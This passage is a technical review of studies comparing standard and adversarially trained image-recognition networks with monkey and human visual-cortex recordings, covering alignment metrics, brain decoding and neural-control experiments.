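$$\text{DVC} = \frac{r_{\text{cross}}}{r_{\text{self}}}$$

Here $r_{\text{cross}}$ is the geometric mean of the four correlations between a half of one observer and a half of the other, and $r_{\text{self}}$ is the geometric mean of the two correlations between halves of the same observer. For example, suppose the four cross-correlations are all 0.24, the monkey's halves correlate at 0.50 and the network's at 0.72. Then $r_{\text{self}}$ is $\sqrt{0.50 \times 0.72} = 0.60$, and the DVC is 0.40.

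For networks, the researchers always used the last layer before the classifier. The table gives the average results.

| Comparison | DVC |
|---|---|
| One monkey with the other, V4 and IT together | 0.57 |
| One monkey with the other, V4 only | 0.63 |
| One monkey with the other, IT only | 0.41 |
| 43 standard ImageNet networks with the monkeys | 0.29 |
| 9 adversarially trained networks with the monkeys | 0.27 |
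| 13 networks trained on larger datasets with the monkeys | 0.24 |
| Raw pixels with each monkey | 0.15 and 0.20 |
| Adversarially trained networks with one another | 0.69 |

Adversarial training did not improve networks' DVCs with the monkeys, even after accounting for differences in clean accuracy. Among the 43 standard networks, the more accurate ones had lower DVCs ($r = -0.70$), whereas early Brain-Score results suggested that more accurate networks match the brain better. The adversarially trained networks average about 70% accuracy on clean ImageNet photographs, compared with 76% for the standard ones. Based on the trend among standard networks, networks with 70% accuracy should have a DVC about 0.03 higher than average, but the adversarially trained networks' DVC was 0.02 lower than average.

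Greater robustness didn't help either. The ten adversarially trained networks listed in the paper's appendix (the text counts nine) had robust accuracies ranging from 25% to 60%, but their DVCs with the monkeys varied by only about 0.02.

The comparison could still have missed a benefit. The V1 gains usually appear in earlier layers than the one the DVC study examined. The networks also come from RobustBench, where the usual ImageNet budget is an $L_\infty$ change of 4/255. Spread over a whole image, that amounts to an $L_2$ change of about 6, which is larger than any training budget in Ren and Bashivan's V4 comparison. In that comparison, the match peaked at a small budget and then declined, so a ResNet-50 trained at an $L_2$ budget of 0.25 might have done better. Qian and colleagues replicated the accuracy trend with a third monkey from another experiment, but they tested only standard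 networks in that check.

The raw pixels of these pictures alone reached more than half of the standard networks' DVC. The categories differ in their outlines, so a linear classifier on the pixels could tell two categories apart 70% of the time. Some of the agreement between networks and monkeys therefore probably comes from the simplicity of the pictures.

### How networks can agree with one another but not with the brain

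The adversarially trained networks agreed with one another (0.69) more than the two monkeys did (0.57), but had little in common with the monkeys. A simple model shows how the numbers fit together. Suppose that each robust network's decision variable, scaled to a variance of 1, is a sum of three unrelated parts:

$$D = aB + bS + cU$$

$B$ is what the two monkeys share, $S$ is what the robust networks share with each other but not with the monkeys, and $U$ is specific to each network. Since the monkeys correlate at 0.57, each must correlate with $B$ at $\sqrt{0.57}$, or about 0.75. A network that correlates with the monkeys at 0.27 therefore correlates with $B$ at $a = 0.27/0.75 = 0.36$. Two such networks would correlate at only $a^2 = 0.13$ if they shared only $B$, so the other 0.56 of their correlation has to come from $S$.

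Adversarial training is a plausible source of $S$. It penalises every network for sensitivity to the same kinds of small pixel change on the same photographs, so it steers different architectures towards features that withstand those changes. But the brain did not develop under a limit on the largest change to any colour value, and it may rely on other features. Shared training recipes probably also contribute. Six of the ten networks in the appendix come from two research projects, and standard networks from the same family also agree more than those from different families.

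Agreement between networks often does go with a better match to IT. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* compared 162 networks that differed in architecture, training goal and training data. Those whose internal dimensions appeared in many other networks predicted macaque IT better ($r = 0.74$). The two findings are compatible if the match to IT depends on why the networks agree. Networks built and trained in different ways most likely arrive at the same dimension because of the visual world, which also shaped the brain, but networks that share an unusual training procedure could agree because of that procedure.

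### Predicting network units from neurons

Neural predictivity measures how well a network's units predict the responses of neurons in the brain. To measure reverse predictivity, the experimenter instead predicts each network unit from a weighted sum of the neurons' responses, then averages the explained variance over the units.

The difference between the two directions matters when a network has units that resemble nothing in the brain. Suppose a layer has 1,000 units, of which 300 respond to features that IT neurons also signal and 700 respond to something else. In the forward direction, the readout can give the 700 units almost no weight, so they don't lower the score. In the reverse direction, the score averages how well the neurons predict each unit. If the neurons explain 60% of the variance in the 300 units and none in the 700, the average is 18%. Removing 400 of the unpredictable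 units would raise it to 30% and leave the forward score unchanged.

Muzellec and Kar (2025), in *Reverse Predictivity*, found that networks explaining about 50% of the variance in macaque IT responses often contained units that the IT neurons could not predict. By contrast, predictions from one monkey to another worked equally well in both directions. The units that IT could predict were also better at predicting human behaviour. According to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), the experiment used 1,320 pictures of ten kinds of object and 300 more of the same objects as outlines, drawings or artworks.

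The monkey-to-monkey result shows that a sample of IT neurons is enough to predict other IT neurons. It's weaker evidence that the network's unpredictable units have no counterpart in the brain, because a unit might depend on IT features that no electrode recorded. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) also maps in both directions and uses the mappings that work between animals as the standard for comparing a network with a brain.

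Muzellec and Kar name adversarial robustness as one influence on reverse predictivity, along with the number of features and the training objective. Adversarial training plausibly raises reverse predictivity because it suppresses units that respond to faint pixel patterns, which IT probably ignores. A network could then improve on this score without predicting IT neurons any better, which would be consistent with the equal forward scores that Prince and colleagues found.

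*Reverse Predictivity at CIAN Postdoctoral Seminar*, the abstract of a talk by Muzellec, reports that larger networks and networks optimised for a single task did better in the forward direction but worse in reverse, while networks trained on several behaviourally meaningful tasks improved in both.

Changing the eigenspectrum, which adversarial training also alters, tests the mechanism more directly. Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026), in *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, trained ResNet-50s without labels and added a penalty that pulled one layer's power-law exponent towards a chosen value. They compared this layer with 168 IT recording sites. At the highest exponents, from 1.2 to 1.6, reverse explained variance rose from 12% to 29%. The layer's variance had become concentrated in fewer dimensions, so there was less for the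 neural responses to predict.

Forward explained variance fell, apparently by more than the "modest" loss Kostousov and colleagues describe. Their combined score, the harmonic mean of the forward and reverse scores, rose from about 20% to 31%. Together with the reverse scores, this implies that the forward score dropped from more than 40% to about a third. None of the networks had adversarial training, which raised the exponent only slightly in Kong and colleagues' matched pairs. If adversarial training affected reverse predictivity only through the exponent, the gain should therefore be much smaller than the one from this penalty.

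### Decoding human brain scans with a robust CLIP

A brain decoder uses a person's brain scan to predict how a network would represent the picture the person was looking at. Many decoders use CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with their captions. CLIP represents each picture as a list of 768 numbers called an embedding. In *Rethinking Brain Decoding with CLIP*, Bok, Waseda and colleagues (2026) kept the decoder's design fixed and replaced CLIP's embeddings with those of adversarially trained versions of CLIP.

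They used two training methods. TeCoA attacks CLIP's images and trains it to match them with the right category name anyway. FARE uses no text. It trains the network $\phi$ to minimise

$$\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \|\phi(z) - \phi_{\text{CLIP}}(x)\|_2^2$$

Here $x$ is a picture, $z$ is the most damaging altered version within the budget, and $\phi_{\text{CLIP}}$ is the original network. FARE keeps the embedding of an attacked picture close to CLIP's embedding of the clean one. With a budget of zero, the loss would be zero from the start and CLIP would not change, so the original CLIP is a fair control for FARE. TeCoA would change CLIP even without attacks, because it also trains the network to recognize categories.

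The decoder is a single linear map from fMRI voxels (small cubes of brain tissue) to the embedding. It is trained to make its prediction closer to the right picture's embedding than to those of the other 127 pictures in a batch. The main test data were scans of eight people from the Natural Scenes Dataset, which has a shared test set of 982 photographs. A second dataset, Generic Object Decoding (GOD), covers five people and 50 test pictures from categories absent from the training data. The table shows how often the decoder's prediction was closest to the picture the person had seen. The last column shows a direct comparison of similarity matrices from the scans and the network, without a decoder.

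| Target network | Natural Scenes, correct picture | GOD, correct picture | Similarity to scans (RSA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 20% | 29% | 0.285 |
| FARE, 2/255 | 30% | 34% | 0.350 |
| FARE, 4/255 | 33% | 37% | 0.366 |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 27% | 42% | 0.386 |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 30% | 52% | 0.425 |

Every robust version beat CLIP in all three columns, and on the Natural Scenes data each did so for all eight people. Within each method, the larger training budget did better, whereas in the V4 results the largest budgets worsened the match. Ridge regression decoders were much less accurate and gave a less regular pattern. With them, CLIP reached 8% on the GOD data, FARE 6% at the larger budget and TeCoA 17%.

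Better decoding doesn't show that robust networks contain more of what the brain represents, because a simpler target might be easier to predict, as in the example of the 1,000 units. But simplicity can't fully explain the better decoding, because a network that gave nearly the same embedding to every picture would be easy to predict but useless for telling 982 pictures apart. Adversarial training seems to remove differences between pictures that the scans don't reflect and keep many of the differences that they do.

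These results are hard to attribute to high-level cortex. For the Natural Scenes data, Bok and colleagues kept every voxel with a reliable enough signal, regardless of area, and for GOD they used all of visual cortex. The gain could come largely from V1 and V2, where adversarial training was already known to help. Running the same decoders on IT-like areas alone would settle this.

The conflict with the DVC result may come partly from the data, since the DVC study used monkey neurons and eight categories of rendered objects, while the other used human scans and varied photographs. DVC also keeps only the axis that separates two categories, so a better match in the rest of the representation would not affect it. The choice of measure is probably not the whole explanation, because Qian and colleagues found that RSA and DVC tended to rank networks similarly on the monkey data. CLIP may also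 have had more to gain from adversarial training than an ordinary ImageNet classifier, since the 13 networks trained on larger datasets, a group that included CLIP, had the lowest average DVC.

### Why alignment scores separate networks poorly

Equal prediction scores for a standard and a robust network are weak evidence that the two resemble the brain equally, because many very different networks get nearly the same score. *Only Brains Align with Brains* tested this with 47 networks and brain scans of ten people. The researchers resampled the ten people to get a 95% confidence interval for the best network's average score in each brain area, and counted any network whose average fell inside that interval as equivalent to the best. In most areas, several networks were equivalent, including ones trained on video, on captioned pictures and on 3D scenes.

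The best networks also predicted a person's scans at least as well as another person's scans did in almost every area. Once networks reach that level, a higher linear prediction score no longer means that a network is more like a human brain. Comparisons of similarity matrices (RSA) showed no such ceiling, which may be why adversarial training visibly changed CLIP's RSA scores.

Scores this close together also weaken any correlation with robustness. If the true scores of the networks have a standard deviation of $\sigma_t$ and the measurement error has one of $\sigma_e$, then

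$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_t^2}{\sigma_t^2+\sigma_e^2}}$$

If IT scores had a true spread of 0.02 and an error of 0.03 (both invented values), a true correlation of 0.73 with robust accuracy would be measured as 0.40. A weak measured correlation could therefore mean that IT scores and robust accuracy are unrelated or that the scores are too imprecise to show the relation.

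The stricter test in *Only Brains Align with Brains* compares a network layer's relations to several brain areas with those of a real brain area. For example, one person's V1 might predict another person's V1, V2, V4 and a face-selective area with scores of 1.0, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2. If the layer that best predicts V1 scores 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 on those areas in network A, and 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.7 in network B, both networks have a V1 score of 0.6, but A's pattern correlates with the brain's at 0.99 and B's at −0.95. With real networks, the test sharply reduced the number of candidates for most areas, and it ruled out V-JEPA 2, a family of video models with the best overall prediction scores, for most areas. None of the 47 networks was adversarially trained, so it remains open whether a robust network with a better V1 score also relates to the rest of visual cortex as V1 does.

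Networks can also have the same score while predicting different parts of a brain area's response. Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prediction Accuracy*, used repeated scans of eight people viewing 515 photographs to identify response patterns in V1 to V4 that recurred reliably. Three patterns accounted for 89% of the total weight on average. Other people's brain responses recovered 96% of the strongest pattern and 87% of the top ten combined. In some cases, a trained network and the same architecture with random weights predicted an area about equally accurately but recovered different patterns. An adversarially trained and a standard ResNet-50 with equal IT scores could also recover different patterns.

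## Tests that alter the image

A standard network and an adversarially trained one can predict IT responses to ordinary photographs equally well but make different predictions for an altered photograph. Researchers look for such differences in two ways. Some compute how much a small change to an image shifts a network's predicted response. Others use a network to design altered images, show them to a monkey, and check whether the neurons respond as predicted. In direct comparisons, images designed with adversarially trained networks control neurons better than those designed with standard networks, though even adversarially trained networks classify unusual pictures differently from people.

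### Why ordinary photographs hide the difference

Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*, trace the problem to the linear readout. Suppose a neuron's true response is a weighted sum $w^\top x$ of image features $x$, and the experimenter's fit gives weights $\hat w$ instead of $w$. If the features are uncorrelated, the average squared error over photographs is

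$$\sum_i \lambda_i\,(\hat w_i - w_i)^2$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance of feature $i$ across photographs. A wrong weight on a feature that barely varies between photographs adds almost nothing to this error, so the fit may never correct it.

To increase the neuron's response, the experimenter changes the image features along $\hat w$, the direction the model predicts will work best. For a change of length 1, the model predicts a rise of $\|\hat w\|$, but the real rise is $w^\top \hat w / \|\hat w\|$. The variances $\lambda_i$ appear in neither expression, so an error in the weight of a low-variance feature, which hardly affected prediction, is no longer scaled down.

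In an invented example, photographs vary in a coarse feature with a variance of 1 and a fine feature with a variance of 0.001. A neuron responds only to the coarse feature, with weights (1, 0), while a model of it has weights (1, 3). The model's predictions correlate with the neuron's responses at 0.996 across photographs. But a change of length 1 along the model's weights raises its prediction by 3.16 and the neuron's response by only 0.32, because most of the change is in the fine feature.

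Real networks seem to fail in much the same way. Wang and colleagues report that networks poor at controlling neurons tended to add fine detail to the images, which affected the neurons less. Some of these networks could still predict which images designed with other networks would work. The model in the example can also do this, since it correctly predicts a rise of 1 when someone else raises only the coarse feature by 1.

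This theory is linear, but a real network first turns pixels into features through many nonlinear layers. Adversarial training changes those layers so that the features are less sensitive to faint pixel patterns. The readout then probably has fewer misleading features to use, which would explain how adversarial training could improve control without improving prediction.

### How far a small change shifts the prediction

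In *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard, encoding models*, McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) measured how easily altering an image changes a predicted brain response. They used functional MRI scans of four people viewing photographs and focused on three brain areas that respond most to faces, bodies and scenes respectively. They compared 14 standard networks, including convolutional networks, vision transformers and models trained on pictures with text, with ResNet-50s adversarially trained at several perturbation budgets. For each network, they fitted a ridge regression readout on 485 images and tested it on 515 others.

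Prediction accuracy barely differed across the networks. After the researchers divided each network's score by the highest score, the variance across networks was 0.001, so the standard deviation was about 3% of the best score.

They then attacked the encoding models. For voxel $i$, the sensitivity is the largest change in predicted response that a perturbation within the budget can cause:

$$s_i = \max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon} \big|\,g_i(f(x+\delta)) - g_i(f(x))\,\big|$$

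Here $f$ is the network up to the chosen layer and $g_i$ is the fitted readout for that voxel. A high value means a fragile prediction. McNeal and Ratan Murty ran one attack to raise each prediction and one to lower it, and kept the larger change in the prediction. Their main limit on the image change was an $L_2$ norm of 5, or about three colour levels per pixel value if spread evenly. People could not detect changes of this size in a pilot test.

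Standard networks were highly sensitive even at a budget of 1. In one example, a barely visible change to a photograph of a face moved the predicted response of the face area far outside its usual range, while a shuffled version of the same noise had little or no effect. Adversarially trained networks were much more stable. *Small-scale adversarial perturbations expose key differences between ANN-based vision encoding models* (McNeal, Deb and Ratan Murty, 2025), an earlier poster from the same laboratory, reports a normalized variance across networks of 0.025 for sensitivity and 0.002 for accuracy. These correspond to standard deviations of about 16% and 4% of the highest value.

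A wide spread makes it easy to tell networks apart but doesn't show which one is more like the brain. A model that predicted the same response to every image would have zero sensitivity but be useless. Adversarial training also directly reduces a network's sensitivity to small changes, so its success on this measure is partly a result of the training itself.

The laboratory's 2024 workshop abstract, *Small-scale adversarial perturbations expose differences between predictive encoding models*, attributed a loss of prediction accuracy to adversarial training. The 2025 poster abstract also reports this loss, but the later paper does not. Neither abstract gives its size, so it may have been small. Both also report that sparse readouts, which use only a few of a layer's units, made encoding models more robust, and the poster adds that they did so without reducing accuracy. Sensitivity therefore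 depends on the readout as well as the network.

### Which perturbations transfer between networks

If two networks predict a brain area's response for the same reasons, a perturbation that changes one prediction should change the other. McNeal and Ratan Murty tested this using the predicted response averaged over 50 reliable voxels per area. They altered images with a single attack step along the gradient of one network's prediction, then gave the altered images to every other network.

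To a first approximation, the second network's prediction changes by

$$\epsilon\,\|\nabla_B\|\cos\phi$$

where $\nabla_B$ is the second network's gradient and $\phi$ is the angle between the two gradients. If they are at right angles, the perturbation does nothing to the second network, however fragile it is. Perturbations computed on one standard network had little effect on the others, and the directions to which different standard networks were most sensitive were almost at right angles. The networks predicted the brain equally well but depended on different features of the image.

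Perturbations computed on adversarially trained networks transferred better, especially to other adversarially trained networks. Shared architecture may explain part of this, since the adversarially trained networks were all ResNet-50s that differed only in training budget, while the standard networks had many designs. It can't explain the transfer to standard networks of other designs.

The researchers also reversed the test, increasing the perturbation size allowed for each network until its predicted response changed by a fixed amount. Adversarially trained networks needed larger perturbations, which visibly changed what the picture showed, while standard networks needed such small ones that the picture looked the same. For the adversarially trained networks, perturbations meant to raise the face area's response made images more face-like, and those meant to lower it removed face-like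 features. Random noise of the same size affected other networks less than these perturbations did, so size alone doesn't explain why the perturbations transfer.

These are predictions about the brain, and McNeal and Ratan Murty did not record new brain responses to test them. They reasoned that brain responses should hardly change when people can't see any difference in the image. Recordings from monkeys suggest otherwise, at least for small groups of neurons.

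### How sensitive IT neurons are

Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological*, neural representations, attacked neurons in a macaque's IT. An attacker needs the gradient of the response, which no one can compute for a living brain, so the team used a network as a stand-in:

1. They started with an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and added a readout with one output for each of 21 recording sites.
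2. For each site, they used PGD to find small image changes that would raise or lower the predicted response.
3. They showed the monkey the original and altered images and recorded the responses.
4. They retrained the network and its readout on those responses, and repeated the procedure with new images over six days.

The attacks became more effective as the stand-in improved. At an $L_2$ budget of 1, the change they caused in the neurons' responses grew 2.7-fold between the second and sixth days.

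To compare neurons with network units, the team divided each sensitivity by the standard deviation of the responses to unaltered images. A value of 1 means that an attack changes the response about as much as replacing one photograph with another typically does. IT sites were about a tenth as sensitive as units in the last layer before the classifier of a standard ResNet-50, but slightly more sensitive than units in two networks adversarially trained at an $L_2$ budget of 3.

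The measurement probably understates the neurons' sensitivity, because the attacks on neurons relied on an imperfect model, while the attacks on network units used exact gradients and kept the best of 100 runs. Better attacks on the neurons could only make them look more fragile, so the finding that robust units are at least as stable as IT sites should hold.

In an online test, people viewed two images in quick succession and judged whether they were identical. At a perturbation budget of 1, they were right 51% of the time, where guessing gives 50%, yet the IT sites already responded to changes of that size. At larger budgets, an altered picture from a site's least preferred category, such as a dog, could produce as strong a response as a picture from its favourite category. This took a budget of 2.5 for the example site and 4.0 on average over 17 sites. At a budget of 10, altered pictures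 drove the sites to an average of 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for pictures from their favourite categories.

McNeal and Ratan Murty's budget of 5 is above the average needed to overturn a site's category preference, so a perfect model of an IT site should predict large changes at that budget. A brain-scan voxel, however, pools a great many neurons, so an attack tailored to one small group may hardly change the total. The right sensitivity for voxels could therefore be much lower than for IT sites, but neither study measured it.

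The most brain-like sensitivity for IT is therefore well below that of a standard network but above zero. Training at too large a budget makes a network less sensitive than the neurons it is meant to model, as happened at a budget of 3. This agrees with the V4 results, where the match peaked at an intermediate training budget. Guo and colleagues also compared ResNet-50s trained at different budgets to find the best starting model of IT. A layer from the network trained at a budget of 2 came first on CKA, on linear prediction and on how well its attacks transferred to neurons without fitting. The transfer test separated the candidates most clearly.

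The monkey's recognition isn't necessarily as fragile as its individual neurons. Guo and colleagues suggest that recognition could be less robust than people assume, or that the IT population or a later area corrects for errors in single sites. An attack tailored to one site can greatly change that site's response without changing the combined signal that identifies the object.

### Using altered images to control neurons

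If an encoding model captures what drives a neuron, an experimenter should be able to use it to alter an image and set the neuron's response. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) tried to shift the responses of about ten IT sites at a time in a chosen pattern, for example by raising the response at one site and leaving the others unchanged. On the first day they recorded responses to at least 10,000 photographs. Overnight they fitted a readout from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 to those responses and used it to alter new images, which they showed the same monkey the next day.

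They measured each result in two parts. Let $\Delta$ be the change in the population's response, in units of each site's normal variation ($\sigma$), and let $u$ be the intended direction, a vector of length 1. For $n$ sites, the intended and unintended parts are

$$\Delta\cdot u \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\|\Delta-(\Delta\cdot u)\,u\|}{\sqrt{n-1}}$$

If the target site rises by $3\sigma$ and four other sites rise by $1\sigma$ each, the intended part is $3\sigma$ and the unintended part is $\sqrt4/\sqrt4 = 1\sigma$.

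In four experiments with three monkeys, the intended shift was typically $2.7\sigma$, more than half of a site's usual range of about $4\sigma$. For single images, it was 2.6 times the unintended shift. Averaging over images first raised the ratio to 4.9, because the unintended shifts differed between images and partly cancelled. The altered images looked almost the same as the originals.

The network predicted larger shifts than the neurons showed, though it generally ranked the directions correctly from easy to hard. The readout may account for much of the error. When the researchers replaced the monkey's neurons with units sampled from the ResNet-50 itself, so that only the readout had to be learned, the ratio of intended to unintended shift was still about five times lower than predicted. This is expected under the regression theory, in which wrong weights harm control more than they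 harm prediction.

Gaziv and colleagues showed that an adversarially trained network can steer IT, but they did not test a standard network, so their results don't show whether adversarial training was necessary. Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of network in *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*. They fitted a standard and an adversarially trained ResNet-50 to responses in face-selective parts of IT in two macaques, using 800 photographs. The two networks predicted responses to new photographs about equally well.

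The team then chose ten starting photographs and the five most reliable sites in each monkey. For each network, they made 11 versions of every photograph, which were meant to raise a site's response in equal steps from below its level for the original to above it. The table shows the average correlation between the intended and recorded responses, with the standard deviation across sites.

| Network used to alter the images | First monkey | Second monkey |
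|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 0.855 ± 0.055 | 0.711 ± 0.123 |
| Standard ResNet-50 | 0.470 ± 0.116 | 0.308 ± 0.189 |

The images based on the adversarially trained network emphasised the contours of faces, and those based on the standard network changed textures such as hair and fur.

The size of the image changes could explain part of the gap. An adversarially trained network needs a larger change to reach the same predicted response, and a larger change might drive face-selective neurons better simply because it is more visible. A second experiment avoids this problem by having both networks predict responses to the same images. Prince and colleagues designed images for which one network predicted strong firing and the other suppression, and only the adversarially trained network's predictions correlated positively with the recordings. Wang (2025), in *Talk at VSS2025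 Symposium Model-optimized stimuli*, adds that firing fell when only the standard network predicted a strong response and rose when only the adversarially trained network did. The features that only the standard network used were therefore misleading for predicting these neurons' responses. Tests of human hearing gave a similar result, using sounds designed to make a standard and an adversarially trained network disagree.

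The experiment sampled only five sites per monkey, all in face-selective cortex, and compared only two networks. Wang (2025), in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, describes a larger experiment with recordings from V3, V4 and anterior IT in five macaques, and ten networks that included AlexNet, ResNets and vision transformers. All the networks except AlexNet predicted neural responses to held-out photographs about equally well. The adversarially trained ResNet and vision transformer consistently produced images that changed the neurons' responses as intended, with correlations above 0.8 at some recording sites. According to Reznik and colleagues, an August 2026 preprint by Prince, Wang and colleagues, *Parametric neural control differentiates top neural network models of primate visual cortex*, also found stronger control with adversarially trained networks than with standard ones.

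These experiments are good evidence that adversarial training makes a network better at predicting how neurons respond when an image changes. They are weaker evidence that a higher control score predicts robustness, because they again compare networks with and without adversarial training. A useful next step would be to test whether, among standard networks, those with higher control scores also keep more accuracy under attack.

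### Where robust networks disagree with people

In 2020, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte found that when a standard and an adversarially trained network disagreed about a handwritten digit or tiny photograph, people tended to agree with the adversarially trained one. Comparing two robust networks is a harder test. In the experiment by Reznik and colleagues described earlier, the four classifiers used to make the pictures agreed with people only at chance level. Another 17 robust classifiers did better, but still agreed with people less than people agreed with each other.

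Ambiguous pictures don't explain the four classifiers' low agreement with people. Even on pictures that all ten viewers labelled the same way, each classifier agreed with them only 45% to 55% of the time. When viewers marked a choice as certain, the classifiers agreed with it 48% to 53% of the time, while the majority vote of the other viewers matched it at least 92.6% of the time.

Reznik and colleagues checked that a single classifier could have scored well on its own pictures by simulating participants whose choices followed that classifier's predictions, with realistic variation between people. The classifier agreed with the simulated participants 85% to 88% of the time.

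Among the 17 other classifiers, the more robust ones did not agree better with people. The researchers correlated two measures of agreement with each classifier's size, clean accuracy and accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack at 4/255. The six rank correlations ranged from −0.31 to 0.15, and none was significant. With 17 networks, a correlation must reach about 0.48 to be significant even without correcting for multiple tests, so the analysis could have missed a moderate relationship. All 17 also kept 42% to 64% accuracy under the attack, so the comparison can't show whether robust networks agree with people better than standard ones do.

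These results are compatible with the control experiments. Adversarial training teaches a network how to classify images within a small distance of its training photographs, but does not directly teach it where category boundaries should lie further away. The control experiments alter real photographs, whereas the disputed pictures came from an image generator and could lie far from any photograph. In a test using decision variable correlation, adversarial training also brought no gain in how networks separate categories, although that test used unaltered pictures of rendered objects.

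The four classifiers used to generate the images were trained with an $L_\infty$ perturbation budget of 4/255, or about 6 in $L_2$. That is above the $L_2$ budget of 2 that gave the best model of IT sites, and far above the 0.25 that gave a good model of V4. Repeating the experiment with networks trained at smaller budgets would show whether those networks' categories are closer to people's.
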